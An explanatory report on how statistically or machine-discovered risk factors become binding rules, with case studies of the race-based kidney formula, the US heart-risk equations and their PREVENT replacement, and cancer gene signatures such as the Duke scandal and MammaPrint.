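# How machine-discovered risk factors enter binding guidelines, and what checks exist

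## Risk factors, risk scores and how guidelines bind

Many of the rules that doctors, lenders and judges follow are based on patterns that researchers found in data, such as people with a certain measured characteristic falling ill, missing payments or committing another crime more often than others. Someone builds that finding into a score, and an authority writes the score into a rule. A modelling choice can then determine what happens to a particular person years later.

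Jazmin Evans, a student in Philadelphia, joined the US waiting list for a kidney in April 2019. Her priority depended partly on her waiting time, and an estimate of her kidney function determined when that time could start. The formula for the estimate contained a term for race that made Black patients' kidneys look healthier than they were. Her hospital later reviewed her old laboratory tests and found that she should have qualified in September 2015, according to WHYY's *A biased test kept thousands of Black people from getting a kidney*. She received a credit of three and a half years of waiting time, and then a transplant. More than 21,000 Black candidates have received such credits, with a median of 1.7 years, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026).

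A risk factor is a measured characteristic that is associated with a higher or lower chance of an outcome, whether or not it causes the outcome. It must also come before the outcome, a condition in *Epidemiological Methods* that rules out symptoms and after-effects of an illness. The term has the same meaning in criminal justice. *Assessing Risk* (2019), a study of sentencing in Virginia, defines a risk factor as any item that correlates with a later outcome, even if it is not a cause.

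A risk score combines several risk factors into one estimate of how likely the outcome is. Some scores are sums of points that can be added by hand, and others are calculated with an equation. A threshold is the value of the score at which a rule changes what happens to the person. The US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel that rates preventive care, uses a typical threshold in *Statin Use for the Primary Prevention of Cardiovascular Disease in Adults* (2022). It recommends a statin (a cholesterol-lowering drug) for adults aged 40 to 75 who have at least one cardiovascular risk factor and a ten-year risk of 10% or more. Someone at 10.1% falls under this recommendation and someone at 9.9% does not, although their risks are practically the same.

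### Ranking people and getting the risk right

A score can rank people well and still get their risks badly wrong. Statistical discrimination is how well a score ranks people who have the outcome above people who do not. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen person with the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed rates. If a score is well calibrated, about 10 in every 100 people with a predicted risk of 10% go on to have the outcome.

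Suppose that 300 people fall into three equal groups, and that a score doubles everyone's risk:

| Group | People | Heart attacks in ten years | Observed risk | Score's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 5 | 5% | 10% |
| B | 100 | 10 | 10% | 20% |
| C | 100 | 20 | 20% | 40% |

The doubled score puts the groups in the right order. Its AUC is 0.66, the same as for a score with the correct risks of 5%, 10% and 20%, because AUC depends only on order. (It is below 1 because neither score separates the 20 people in group C who have a heart attack from the 80 who don't.) But if the rule is to treat everyone at 20% or above, the correct score selects 100 people and the doubled score selects 200.

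*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a very similar case involving two British heart-risk scores. In a test on 2 million patients, NICE Framingham ranked patients by risk slightly better than QRISK2-2011, with an AUC of 0.776 against 0.771. But NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At a threshold of 20%, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, while QRISK2-2011 would have selected 110.

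Most papers that introduce scores don't report calibration, even though thresholds magnify calibration errors. Arshi, Wynants and colleagues (2025), in *Number of Publications on New Clinical Prediction Models*, examined a random sample of 109 papers that developed medical scores by regression, the standard statistical method for fitting an outcome to several factors at once. Of these, 80% reported statistical discrimination, but 28% gave any information on calibration. Only 14 included an external validation, which tests a finished score on people from a different place, time or institution than those it was built on. Calibration often fails in such tests. Van Calster and colleagues describe a score for blocked coronary arteries, built on 5,677 patients at 18 centres, whose estimates proved too high and too extreme when other researchers tried it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck.

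### Association, prediction and cause

"X is a risk factor for Y" can mean that X is associated with Y, that knowing X improves predictions of Y, or that X causes Y. Medical researchers often switch between these meanings. Reinhammar and Waernbaum (2025), in *Covariate selection strategies and estimands*, reviewed 66 observational papers from leading medical journals and their sister journals. Such journals often discourage causal language in observational studies, yet some authors discussed their risk factors as targets for intervention, which makes sense only if the factors are causes. Schooling and Jones (2018), in *Clarifying questions about "risk factors"*, attribute the confusion to using one term both for identifying whom to help and for identifying what to change.

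C-reactive protein, or CRP, is a good test case. The liver releases it during inflammation, and a cheap blood test measures it.

The association between C-reactive protein (CRP) and cardiovascular risk is well established. *C-reactive protein and cardiovascular risk in the general population* (Kurt, Reugels and colleagues, 2025) followed 448,653 British volunteers without known arterial disease for a median of almost 14 years. After adjustment for age, smoking, blood pressure and many illnesses and drugs, people with CRP above 3 mg/L had a 34% higher risk of a heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death than people below 1 mg/L. The absolute difference was only 0.66 percentage points (2.63% against 1.97%).

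Whether CRP improves prediction depends a lot on how improvement is measured. Kurt and colleagues added it to SCORE2, the standard European heart-risk score, and reported a "net reclassification improvement" of 14.1%. This version of the measure counts every shift of a person's estimate in the right direction, however small, and most of the gain came from people who never had an event. *Polygenic risk scores in cardiovascular risk prediction* used the C-index, a close relative of the AUC, and reported that adding CRP to the conventional factors raised it by 0.004 from 0.710. Kurt and colleagues reasonably object that the C-index understates the value of new markers when the old ones already rank people well, but neither result is enough to decide whether a clinic should run the test. Petroaie, Cosovanu and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Risk Markers to Preventive Action* that a marker that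 barely moves the C-index can still change decisions for people close to a treatment threshold, so it matters how many people are near it.

It is normal for a factor that is firmly associated with a disease to predict it weakly. *Interpretation of Genetic Association Studies* illustrates this with a calculation for a yes-or-no marker, such as a gene variant. The odds ratio compares the odds of carrying the marker among people with a disease to the odds among people without it. With an odds ratio of 1.5, a marker that correctly flags 80% of people with the disease also wrongly flags about 73% of those without it. Even with an odds ratio of 10, far higher than most genetic studies find, it wrongly flags 29%.

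CRP probably doesn't cause heart disease. Something else might raise both CRP and the risk of heart disease, or early, unnoticed heart disease might raise CRP, as *Inferring Causal Relationships Between Risk Factors and Outcomes* explains. Some people inherit variants of the CRP gene that raise their level of the protein, and inheritance works roughly like random assignment in a trial, so if CRP caused heart disease, these people should have more of it. Petroaie and colleagues cite a risk ratio of 1.00 for each standard deviation of genetically raised CRP (95% confidence interval 0.90 to 1.13), against 1.33 for CRP as measured in the blood. The method assumes that the variants affect the heart only through CRP, which is most plausible for variants in the CRP gene itself. Based on that evidence, Burgess and Cronjé (2024), in *Incorporating biological and clinical insights into variant choice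 for Mendelian randomisation*, see no compelling case that CRP causes coronary disease. They suspect the interleukin-6 receptor, which acts earlier in the same inflammatory pathway.

LDL cholesterol, by contrast, does cause heart attacks, as cohort studies, genetic studies and randomised trials all show, and lowering it prevents them. Yet CRP ranked above LDL cholesterol as a predictor in Kurt and colleagues' data. Guidelines can reasonably use a predictor that isn't a cause to select patients for statins, but the treatment targets they set need to be causes.

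### Degrees of bindingness

A binding guideline is a rule or recommendation that people must follow, or that has consequences for them if they don't. Advisory recommendations, the weakest form of guidance, barely meet that definition. The Task Force cannot penalise a doctor who reads its advice on statins and prescribes nothing. US states treat risk scores in sentencing similarly, according to *Assessing Risk*, and let judges consider or ignore them.

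Some guidelines allow departures but require reasons for them. The US federal sentencing guidelines recommend a sentencing range that rises with points for past convictions. Judges may sentence outside that range, but they must state why, which takes effort and gives an appeal court something to examine.

A condition of payment or coverage works through money. Under the U.S. Code's *Coverage of preventive health services*, private health plans must cover any service that the Task Force rates A or B, at no charge to the patient. The statin recommendation has a B, so it is advice to doctors but binding on insurers. The Task Force's membership therefore affects what insurers must cover. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the coverage requirement because the health secretary can remove the Task Force's members and review their recommendations. In September 2026 the secretary, Robert F. Kennedy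 Jr., appointed eight new members, nearly four months after dismissing the two vice chairs (Gleeson, 2026, *Kennedy appoints 8 new US Preventive Services Task Force members*).

Allocation rules decide who gets something scarce, and they leave the people who apply them little discretion. One way a US patient can start to earn waiting time for a kidney transplant is to have an estimated kidney function of 20 millilitres per minute or less, and a surgeon cannot waive that threshold. The transplant network ordered hospitals to correct the waiting times of patients like Evans, and under OPTN's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations*, it refers hospitals that fail to comply to a committee that can act against them.

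Statutes are the most binding, because only the legislature can change them. The First Step Act of 2018 requires US federal prisons to use risk assessment when they allocate programmes and release prisoners, so prison governors have to use risk scores even if they distrust them.

Whatever the guideline's legal status, laboratory software applied the kidney formula automatically, so a doctor might never see its race term and have no occasion to disagree with it. WHYY notes that even doctors may not realise how widely such formulas affect care.

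### What "machine-discovered" covers

A risk factor is machine-discovered when it was found by a statistical or machine-learning search of data rather than proposed in advance by a theory. The term covers much ordinary medical research. The coronary score that went wrong in Innsbruck came from a regression on a few thousand records. In 13 of the papers that Reinhammar and Waernbaum reviewed, the researchers chose candidate factors and then decided which to keep by stepwise selection, which adds or drops candidates one at a time according to a numerical criterion.

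With deep learning, reviewers no longer have a list of candidate factors to read and object to. A neural network trained on mammograms, for example, can estimate a woman's risk of cancer from patterns in the image that no radiologist has named. AI agents can also choose the hypothesis, so reviewers also need to know how many other hypotheses the agent tried and dropped, because with enough attempts some pattern will fit by luck.

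Guideline writers already have a huge number of clinical prediction models to choose from. Arshi and colleagues estimate that researchers had published nearly 250,000 papers developing such models by 2024, using regression or other methods. They regard this as a lower bound because their search terms date from before machine learning became popular.

### From data set to rule

A finding that ends up in a binding guideline passes, at least in principle, through seven steps.

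1. Data: someone collects records of people's characteristics and of what later happened to them.
2. Score: analysts decide which factors to keep and how much weight each one gets.
3. Test: researchers, preferably not the ones who built the score, validate it externally. They may also check the finding underneath it, by replication (an independent attempt to obtain the same finding with new data) or by reanalysis (an independent attempt to obtain it from the original data).
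4. Approval: a gatekeeper, meaning a body whose approval the finding needs before it becomes part of a rule, accepts or rejects it. The Task Force is one, and so is the board of the transplant network.
5. Threshold: someone picks the value at which treatment changes. Risk is not always the basis for the choice. Virginia set the cut-off on its sentencing score at the level that would divert 25% of eligible offenders from prison if judges followed it consistently.
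6. Use: doctors, loan officers and judges apply the score, override it or forget about it.
7. Review: researchers repeat the test after adoption with newer data, which is called revalidation, and the authority keeps, corrects or withdraws the rule. This can take a long time. The race term entered the kidney formula in 1999, and the transplant network banned it in July 2022.

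## From cohort data to a treatment threshold: heart-disease risk equations

American doctors rely largely on an equation to decide whether to offer a healthy 55-year-old a statin. In November 2013 the American College of Cardiology (ACC) and the American Heart Association (AHA) published the Pooled Cohort Equations and, in an accompanying guideline, told doctors to use them. Researchers soon reported that the equations overestimated risk, in some groups by a factor of two. The ACC and AHA nevertheless kept them until March 2026, when the *Guideline on the Management of Dyslipidemia* (Blumenthal, Morris et al., 2026) replaced them with a set called PREVENT and lowered the thresholds for treatment.

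### Building the 2013 equations

The *2013 ACC/AHA Guideline on the Assessment of Cardiovascular Risk* (Goff, Lloyd-Jones and colleagues, 2013) introduced equations that predict a first heart attack, a stroke or death from coronary heart disease within ten years. The older Framingham score left out strokes and was based on data from White people only. Goff and colleagues excluded bypass operations and stents because the use of these procedures varies a lot between regions, so an equation that predicted them would partly predict doctors' habits. They also considered heart failure but left it out because the available studies had recorded it in too many different ways.

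The risk equations are based on pooled data from several long-running US cohort studies, including the one in Framingham. The data covered 24,626 people aged 40 to 79 who had no cardiovascular disease at the start, and 2,689 events. There are separate equations for White men, White women, Black men and Black women, but the one for White men rests on 1,259 events and the one for Black men on only 238. The studies had too few Hispanic and Asian participants to fit equations for them, so the developers suggested that doctors use the equations for White people instead, and labelled this advice as expert opinion.

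The equations include age, total cholesterol, HDL cholesterol, systolic blood pressure, diabetes and smoking. The group left out diastolic blood pressure, family history, body mass index and chronic kidney disease because none of them significantly improved statistical discrimination once the other factors were included. It left out C-reactive protein and coronary calcium scans because it couldn't test them, since at least one of the cohorts lacked the measurement at the right time. The group also dropped a term for cholesterol-lowering treatment, partly because few participants took it, and this omission became important later.

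### One patient's score

The weights come from a proportional hazards model, a type of regression in which each factor multiplies a person's rate of events by some proportion. The model gives a ten-year risk in this form:

Risk = 1 − S^exp(total − mean)

The total is the sum of the person's measurements, each multiplied by its weight. The mean is the average total in that person's sex and race group, and S is the share of people with an average total who go ten years without an event. Goff and colleagues use the example of a 55-year-old White man who doesn't smoke or have diabetes, with total cholesterol of 213 mg/dL, HDL cholesterol of 50 mg/dL and untreated systolic blood pressure of 120. The equation uses natural logarithms of his measurements.

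| Term | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log age | 12.344 | 4.01 | 49.47 |
| Log total cholesterol | 11.853 | 5.36 | 63.55 |
| Log age × log total cholesterol | −2.664 | 21.48 | −57.24 |
| Log HDL cholesterol | −7.990 | 3.91 | −31.26 |
| Log age × log HDL cholesterol | 1.769 | 15.68 | 27.73 |
| Log untreated systolic pressure | 1.764 | 4.79 | 8.45 |
| Smoking and diabetes | | 0 | 0 |
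| Total (before rounding) | | | 60.69 |

The mean for White men is 61.18, so this man's total is 0.49 below it. Since exp(−0.49) is about 0.61, his rate of events is 61% of the rate for a man with an average total. S for White men is 0.9144, and 0.9144 to the power of 0.61 is about 0.947. Subtracting this from 1 gives a ten-year risk of 5.3%. The same measurements give 6.1% for a Black man, 3.0% for a Black woman and 2.1% for a White woman.

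If this man turns 60 and nothing else about him changes, the equation's estimate of his risk rises to 8.2%. That puts him over the 7.5% threshold at which a separate panel recommended statins in its 2013 guideline on cholesterol treatment.

The baseline, S, affects calibration but not the ranking of people within a group. Raising it from 0.9144 to 0.9562 would halve every White man's estimated rate of events, and the 55-year-old's risk would drop from 5.3% to 2.7%. This kind of adjustment, called recalibration, is relatively easy because it requires up-to-date event rates but no new risk factors.

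### Evidence that the equations ran high

Goff and colleagues reported good results from their own tests. The C-statistic (another name for the C-index) ranged from 0.713 in Black men to 0.818 in Black women, and they judged calibration to be very good. But according to *Statin Treatment in Specific Patient Groups*, the equations were unpublished until the guideline appeared, so outside researchers could test them only after the ACC and AHA had told doctors to use them.

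Ridker and Cook applied the equations to three large cohorts of people without heart disease. Predicted risk exceeded observed risk by 75% to 150%, according to *Prediction of atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease mortality in a nationally representative cohort*. The equations did better in a 2014 test in a population similar to the original one. *Cardiovascular Risk Prediction Models and Scores in the Era of Personalized Medicine* reports that predictions in that test matched observed rates among people with a predicted risk below 7.5% but were too high among people above it. This overestimation is still a problem because the estimate starts to trigger treatment at 7.5%.

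Later studies also mostly found that the equations overestimated risk. Researchers followed patients in a large US health system for five years from 2008 and found that the equations substantially overestimated risk in both sexes and in White, Black, Asian and Hispanic patients, according to MDedge's *Pooled cohort risk equations might overestimate CVD risk*. *Atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease risk assessment* cites a meta-analysis in which women had 76 events for every 100 that the equations predicted. It also cites work in deprived populations where the equations underestimated risk, so a single correction factor would not have made them accurate for everyone.

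A sound equation could appear to overestimate risk in newer data for two reasons. First, statins prevent some heart attacks, and hardly anyone in the original cohorts took them. Second, a study that fails to record some heart attacks will find a lower rate than the true one. Both effects are real, but they would have to be very large to explain what Ridker and Cook found. Blumenthal and colleagues assume that a moderate-intensity statin cuts risk by 35%. On that assumption, a perfect equation would appear to overestimate risk by about 21% if half of a cohort took one, and by about 54% if everyone did. For missed heart attacks alone to make the predicted risk twice the recorded rate, a study would have to miss half of them. Together, the two effects could plausibly account for a good part of the gap, though probably not all of it.

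Lloyd-Jones (2018), in *Risk Assessment Tools for ASCVD Prevention*, defended the equations on different grounds, arguing that researchers had validated them widely and that they were meant to start a discussion between doctor and patient. The guideline did recommend using them this way. But a doctor can correct for an error in that discussion only if she knows roughly how big it is for that patient, and most doctors had no way of knowing.

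### PREVENT

Khan, Matsushita and colleagues (2024), in *Development and Validation of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations*, built the new equations from far more data, covering 3,281,919 people in 25 data sets gathered between 1992 and 2017. They tested the equations on another 3.3 million people. The 2013 equations were based partly on people born before 1930, who had different exposures to risk factors.

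PREVENT uses the same core measurements as the older equations, adds kidney function and statin use, and has no term for race. Kidney disease had failed the test for inclusion in 2013, which suggests that whether a factor gets into an equation can depend on the data the builders happen to have. Doctors can also enter long-term blood sugar, urine albumin (a sign of kidney damage) and postcode, if they have them. Khan and colleagues reported that adding urine albumin moved a calibration measure from 1.39 to 1.05, where 1 is ideal, among the small group of people with very high albumin. PREVENT also allows for the chance that someone dies of another cause, such as cancer, before they would have had a heart attack.

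For the same person, PREVENT usually gives a ten-year risk 40% to 50% lower than the 2013 equations do. That reduction would lower the estimated risk for the 55-year-old in the example from 5.3% to between 2.7% and 3.2%, and his estimated risk at 60 from 8.2% to between 4.1% and 4.9%. His exact result would also depend on his kidney function.

The gain is almost entirely in calibration. Blumenthal and colleagues describe the C-statistics of the two sets as similar, which puts PREVENT somewhere around 0.7 to 0.8, but they report substantially more accurate risks overall and in every demographic subgroup. Independent tests have been favourable too:

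- Scheuermann, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *External Validation of the American Heart Association PREVENT Cardiovascular Disease Risk Equations*, used a national health survey and found PREVENT better on both statistical discrimination and calibration. They could only count deaths, a limitation that the American College of Cardiology's *Validation of AHA PREVENT CVD Risk Equations* (2024) also notes.
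- Yan, Bacong and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations*, studied 361,778 primary care patients, a third of them Asian or Hispanic. PREVENT outperformed the older equations overall and across racial and ethnic groups.
- PREVENT also did better in the Multi-Ethnic Study of Atherosclerosis, a US cohort known as MESA, according to *Biomarkers for Screening and Diagnosis of Heart Failure in Cardiovascular–Kidney–Metabolic Syndrome*.

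All of this concerns risk over ten years or less. PREVENT also estimates 30-year risk for people aged 30 to 59, but there is much less evidence for those estimates. The data were gathered between 1992 and 2017, so few if any participants can have been followed for 30 years, and the estimates must combine shorter periods of follow-up from people of different ages.

### Choosing the threshold

Even with an accurate risk estimate, a guideline committee must decide how much risk justifies a daily pill. Blumenthal and colleagues started from the trials of statins in people without heart disease. Among people with a ten-year risk of 3%, a 35% reduction in risk prevents about one event for every 95 people treated. The committee calculated that, at that risk, a moderate-intensity statin causes about as many new cases of diabetes as it prevents heart attacks and strokes. Above 3%, it prevents more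 heart attacks and strokes than it causes cases of diabetes. For high-intensity statins, which reduce risk more but cause more diabetes, the two numbers are equal at a risk of about 7%.

This calculation counts a new diagnosis of diabetes as equal to a heart attack or a stroke. The committee acknowledges that they aren't equally severe, and notes that people who develop diabetes on statins almost always already had blood sugar close to the diagnostic limit. People with different values would set different thresholds, and more cohort data can't settle that disagreement. Someone who considers a heart attack twice as bad as a diabetes diagnosis would put the threshold at 1.5%, while someone who strongly dislikes taking a daily pill would put it higher.

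The committee also considered continuity, matching each risk band on the old scale to a band on the new one and checking how many people each threshold would select. Among US adults aged 40 to 75 whose treatment depends on their estimated risk, 26 million have a risk of 5% or more under the 2013 equations, and 25 million have a risk of 3% or more under PREVENT. The table shows the matched bands and the treatment advice as summarised in Khan and Eaton's *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*.

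| Band | 2013 equations | PREVENT | Advice on statins in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Under 5% | Under 3% | Lifestyle advice; a statin is reasonable at ages 30 to 59 if LDL cholesterol is 160 to 189 mg/dL or 30-year risk is 10% or more |
| Borderline | 5% to under 7.5% | 3% to under 5% | Reasonable after discussion |
| Intermediate | 7.5% to under 20% | 5% to under 10% | Recommended |
| High | 20% or more | 10% or more | Recommended at high intensity |

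At 55, the man in the example is near the bottom of the borderline band. At 60 he is still in that band, but the 2013 equations would have placed him in the intermediate band, where he would have received a firm recommendation.

Thresholds can also offset a known error in the score. According to Blumenthal and colleagues, the 2013 panel told doctors to start considering statins at 5%, rather than at a lower level, because it suspected the equations might overpredict risk. If so, the panel had already allowed for some of the overestimation that critics later measured. The higher threshold works for people whose risk the equations overstate by the expected amount, but it withholds treatment from those whose risk they get right or understate.

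The number of people a risk threshold selects depends on the equation used to estimate risk. Under the older equations, about 25% of Americans aged 40 to 79 without cardiovascular disease had an estimated risk of 10% or more in 2013, and about 10% of the same population had an estimated risk of 20% or more. A 20% estimate from those equations corresponds to roughly 10% under PREVENT. The US Preventive Services Task Force's 10% threshold, which determines which statin prescriptions insurers must cover in full, would therefore select far fewer people if doctors applied it to PREVENT estimates.

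### Who gains and who loses a recommendation

Diao, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Statin Recommendations among US Adults with the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guidelines*, estimated the new guideline's effect on the population from a national health survey of 24,199 people aged 30 to 79. They counted everyone who already took a statin or would qualify for one under the 2018 guideline, which still used the 2013 equations, and under the new one. The result depends on whether class 2 recommendations are counted along with class 1. In ACC and AHA guidelines, class 1 means that doctors should do something, and class 2 covers weaker advice, such as that a treatment is reasonable.

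| Group | Change, class 1 only (percentage points) | Change, class 2 included (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| All adults 30 to 79 | −1.6 | +11.6 |
| Men | −4.0 | +11.7 |
| Women | +0.6 | +11.4 |
| Age 30 to 39 | +0.6 | +7.8 |
| Age 40 to 49 | −2.1 | +14.8 |
| Age 50 to 59 | −6.0 | +19.7 |
| Age 60 to 69 | −5.0 | +3.3 |
| Age 70 to 75 | −0.8 | −0.2 |
| Age 76 to 79 | +34.6 | +34.6 |
| Black adults | −4.3 | +6.2 |
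| White adults | −1.5 | +12.5 |
| Hispanic adults | −1.1 | +12.1 |
| Asian adults | −0.9 | +11.0 |

Under class 1 recommendations, the number of adults who take statins or are recommended them falls by 3.0 million. Diao and colleagues separated the effects of the equation and the threshold. Switching to PREVENT while keeping the threshold at 7.5% would have removed 10.4 million people from this group, but lowering the threshold to 5% brought back 7.4 million.

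With class 2 included, the number rises by 20.8 million, from 86.2 million to 107.0 million. The committee found that the new threshold selects about as many people as the old one, but it compared only ten-year risk. Most of the increase comes from the rule that a statin is reasonable for people aged 30 to 59 whose 30-year risk is 10% or more. Most adults aged 40 to 59 meet that rule, and almost 80% of Americans in their fifties now qualify under at least one criterion. The 30-year risk estimates are the least tested part of PREVENT, and Diao and colleagues call for external validation of them. They couldn't check the estimates themselves because the survey has no 30-year outcomes.

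The large increase among people aged 76 to 79 occurs because the 2018 guideline based no recommendations on predicted risk after age 75, while the new one extends them to 79. Diao and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 28 trials in which statins had a weaker effect in people over 75, so this group gained a firm recommendation on relatively weak evidence of benefit.

Black adults lose the most at class 1 and gain the least at class 2, which Diao and colleagues attribute mainly to removing race from the equations. Black Americans die of cardiovascular disease at higher rates than White Americans and are already less likely to receive the statins that guidelines recommend, so the treatment gap could widen. The effect on treatment depends heavily on which class a hospital or health system builds into its software, and health systems haven't settled on one.

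### Grading the change

Blumenthal and colleagues gave the use of PREVENT a class 1 recommendation, the strongest available. They rated the evidence B-NR, meaning moderate-quality evidence from non-randomised studies. The 2013 equations had received almost the same grade, class 1 with level B evidence. Randomised trials show that statins work, but Goff and colleagues acknowledged in 2013 that no trial had tested whether using a risk score reduces heart attacks. The class 1 recommendation for PREVENT is likewise based on how well it predicts risk.

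A risk factor needs less evidence to enter the guideline than to enter the equation. In 2013, adding family history did not improve the equations, but Goff and colleagues still allowed doctors to consider it, along with C-reactive protein and coronary calcium, when a decision was uncertain. The 2026 guideline lists more of these "risk enhancers" for people in the borderline band. Blumenthal and colleagues concede that most of them have not yet been shown to add anything to PREVENT. C-reactive protein now has its own recommendation. If a borderline patient has a raised level twice with no other explanation, a high-intensity statin "can be useful". Part of the evidence for this comes from JUPITER, a randomised statin trial, although the benefit in that trial was about what one would expect from lower LDL cholesterol alone.

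The people who build these equations and the people who approve them overlap considerably. Donald Lloyd-Jones co-chaired the group that built the 2013 equations, is an author of PREVENT and sat on the 2026 writing committee. Sadiya Khan, the lead author of PREVENT, belongs to the joint ACC and AHA committee that oversees guidelines. This overlap brings expertise but makes outside tests more important. Outside teams have since confirmed PREVENT's main results. The formal safeguards cover financial ties rather than this overlap. Members with relevant industry ties may not vote on the related sections, and 9 of the 33 authors had such ties, according to White (2026), in *Updated Guidelines on the Management of Dyslipidemia*.

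### Why replacement took more than twelve years

The ACC and AHA planned in 2013 to begin updating their prevention guidelines the following year. Evidence that the equations overestimated risk was available almost at once. By 2018, Yadlowsky, Hayward and colleagues had revised the equations in *Clinical Implications of Revised Pooled Cohort Equations* with newer data and statistical methods, using 26,689 adults from six cohorts. The 2018 cholesterol guideline still kept the original equations and the 7.5% threshold.

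Several things probably contributed to the delay. The two bodies revised their cholesterol guideline only in 2018 and 2026, so they had few occasions to make the change. The argument about statin use and missed events gave them a defensible reason to wait for better data, and the revised equations of 2018 rested on a sample barely larger than the original. Correcting the equations would also have required a new decision about the threshold. Two earlier analyses cited by Diao and colleagues estimated that adopting PREVENT at the old thresholds would have ended statin recommendations for 14 to 17 million adults, a step any committee would hesitate to take.

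The AHA published the replacement, PREVENT, online in November 2023, but doctors did not receive the new thresholds until March 2026. The guideline committee searched the literature in late 2024, and four committees of the ACC and AHA approved the text between October and December 2025.

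## Tests a machine-learned marker must pass: cancer prediction

The heart-disease equations use measurements that doctors were already taking, and anyone with a calculator can check a patient's result. Cancer researchers have searched much larger sets of data for patterns that show which patients need which treatment, first in the activity of thousands of genes and more recently in the pixels of biopsy images. Nobody can tell by looking at a 50-gene score whether it is wrong. The current rules for testing such markers were strongly influenced by a case at Duke University, where doctors used incorrect scores to choose patients' chemotherapy.

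### The Duke gene signatures

In 2006 the oncologist Anil Potti and colleagues at Duke published a method for predicting which chemotherapy drug would work for a patient. They took a standard panel of laboratory-grown cancer cell lines, picked the ones most sensitive and most resistant to a drug, and searched for the genes whose activity differed most between the two groups. A model then used those genes, called a "signature", to classify patients' tumours. Between October 2007 and April 2008 Duke launched three trials that used these tests to assign chemotherapy to patients with lung or breast cancer (Institute of Medicine, *Evolution of Translational Omics*, 2012).

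Two statisticians at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas wanted to help their own colleagues use the method and tried to reproduce it. The published descriptions were too thin, so they worked backwards from the posted data files. Baggerly and Coombes (2009), in *Deriving chemosensitivity from cell lines*, describe what they found:

- For doxorubicin, the Duke team tested its signature on 122 leukaemia samples, with 23 labelled sensitive and 99 resistant. The study that produced the samples had counted 94 sensitive and 28 resistant. Only 84 of the 122 samples were distinct, and one appeared four times, once as sensitive and three times as resistant.
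- For cisplatin, an error of one row in a table meant that the published list named the wrong genes. Four of the 45 entries did not come from the software at all. They included ERCC1 and ERCC4, DNA repair genes that the Duke team had cited as a biological reason to believe the signature.
- For pemetrexed, someone had swapped the sensitive and resistant labels, so the test would tend to recommend the drug to patients it wouldn't help. One of the Duke trials used the signatures to choose between pemetrexed and cisplatin.
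- For a breast cancer combination, the reported AUC was 0.943. Baggerly and Coombes got 0.348, which is worse than guessing.

The usual signs of quality did not expose these clerical errors, which came to light only when the original data were reanalyzed. The signatures had apparently passed tests on independent patients, but the labels in the test data were wrong too. Their biological explanation was plausible, but it rested partly on genes that the software never selected. The doxorubicin errors remained after two published corrections.

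The reanalysis took a long time to have any effect. The MD Anderson group published its first criticisms in 2007. Duke suspended the trials in late 2009 and restarted them in early 2010 after a review. More than 30 statisticians wrote to the National Cancer Institute in July 2010 to object, and Duke ended the trials that November. According to the Duke Chronicle's *IOM promotes 'roadmap' for genomics research* (2012), an investigation of Potti's credentials led to new scrutiny of his published work. Journals began retracting the main papers in late 2010. In 2015 the US Office of Research Integrity concluded that Potti had included false data in published work, a finding he neither admitted nor denied.

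### Data, locking and untouched samples

The National Cancer Institute asked the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, to work out what had gone wrong. The institute found failures in scientific collaboration, journal review, regulatory oversight, and university systems for protecting patients and managing conflicts of interest. In its report, the Institute of Medicine made three main demands of anyone who develops such a test.

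Developers should release their data and code so that outsiders can repeat the analysis without having to work out how it was done, as Baggerly and Coombes had to. This is the requirement that most directly addresses the Duke errors.

Developers should also lock the model before testing it. The Institute of Medicine wanted them to specify the whole computation, including the data cleaning, the weights and the threshold, and leave it unchanged through all later steps. If developers can adjust any of this after seeing test results, the test is no longer independent evidence that the marker works. If a team tries 20 unrelated versions of a worthless marker on the same patients, the chance that at least one reaches the usual standard of significance (p below 0.05) is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%.

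Finally, developers should confirm the locked model on samples that played no part in building it. Both safeguards are needed, because a team that keeps adjusting its model and retesting it on the same samples is in effect training on them.

### MammaPrint and a trial designed around a score

MammaPrint, a breast cancer test, is an example of a successful gene signature. In 2002 Laura van 't Veer and colleagues in Amsterdam measured about 25,000 genes in tumours from 78 young women. They identified 70 genes whose activity separated the 34 women whose cancer spread within five years from the 44 whose cancer didn't.

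A randomised trial called MINDACT then tested whether doctors could safely act on the score. It enrolled 6,693 women in Europe between 2007 and 2011. Doctors estimated each woman's risk once from clinical features, such as tumour size and grade, and once from the 70 genes. They advised chemotherapy when both estimates were high but not when both were low. When the estimates disagreed, doctors followed one chosen at random.

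The main question concerned the 1,550 women with high clinical risk and low genetic risk. Among those who went without chemotherapy, 94.7% survived five years without the cancer spreading to distant organs. The lower confidence limit was 92.5%, just above the 92% standard the investigators had set in advance.

Among these women, those assigned to chemotherapy in MINDACT did better by 1.5 percentage points at five years, but the trial was too small to tell whether the difference was due to chance. At eight years the gap was 2.6 points, and about 5 points among women aged 50 or under. The trial showed that the risk without chemotherapy was low, which is enough for many women to decline it, but a younger woman might reasonably decide otherwise. The first results came 14 years after the discovery of the signature.

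### How the ArteraAI test works

Men whose prostate cancer hasn't spread often have radiotherapy, and many also take testosterone-suppressing drugs for about four months. This hormone therapy can cause hot flushes, sexual problems, and loss of muscle and bone. Most men who have radiotherapy alone never develop metastases, so many of those who take the drugs gain nothing. Artera, a Californian company, sells a test meant to identify the men who benefit.

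Oncologists distinguish between prognostic markers, which show a patient's likely outcome regardless of treatment, and predictive markers, which show who benefits from a particular treatment. Sayyid and Klaassen (2024), in *NCCN 2024 Guidelines Endorse Novel Prostate Test for Precision Risk Stratification*, consider predictive markers more valuable for treatment decisions. The heart-disease equations are prognostic. ArteraAI gives both a prognostic score and a yes-or-no marker of benefit from hormone therapy. The benefit marker is much harder to validate.

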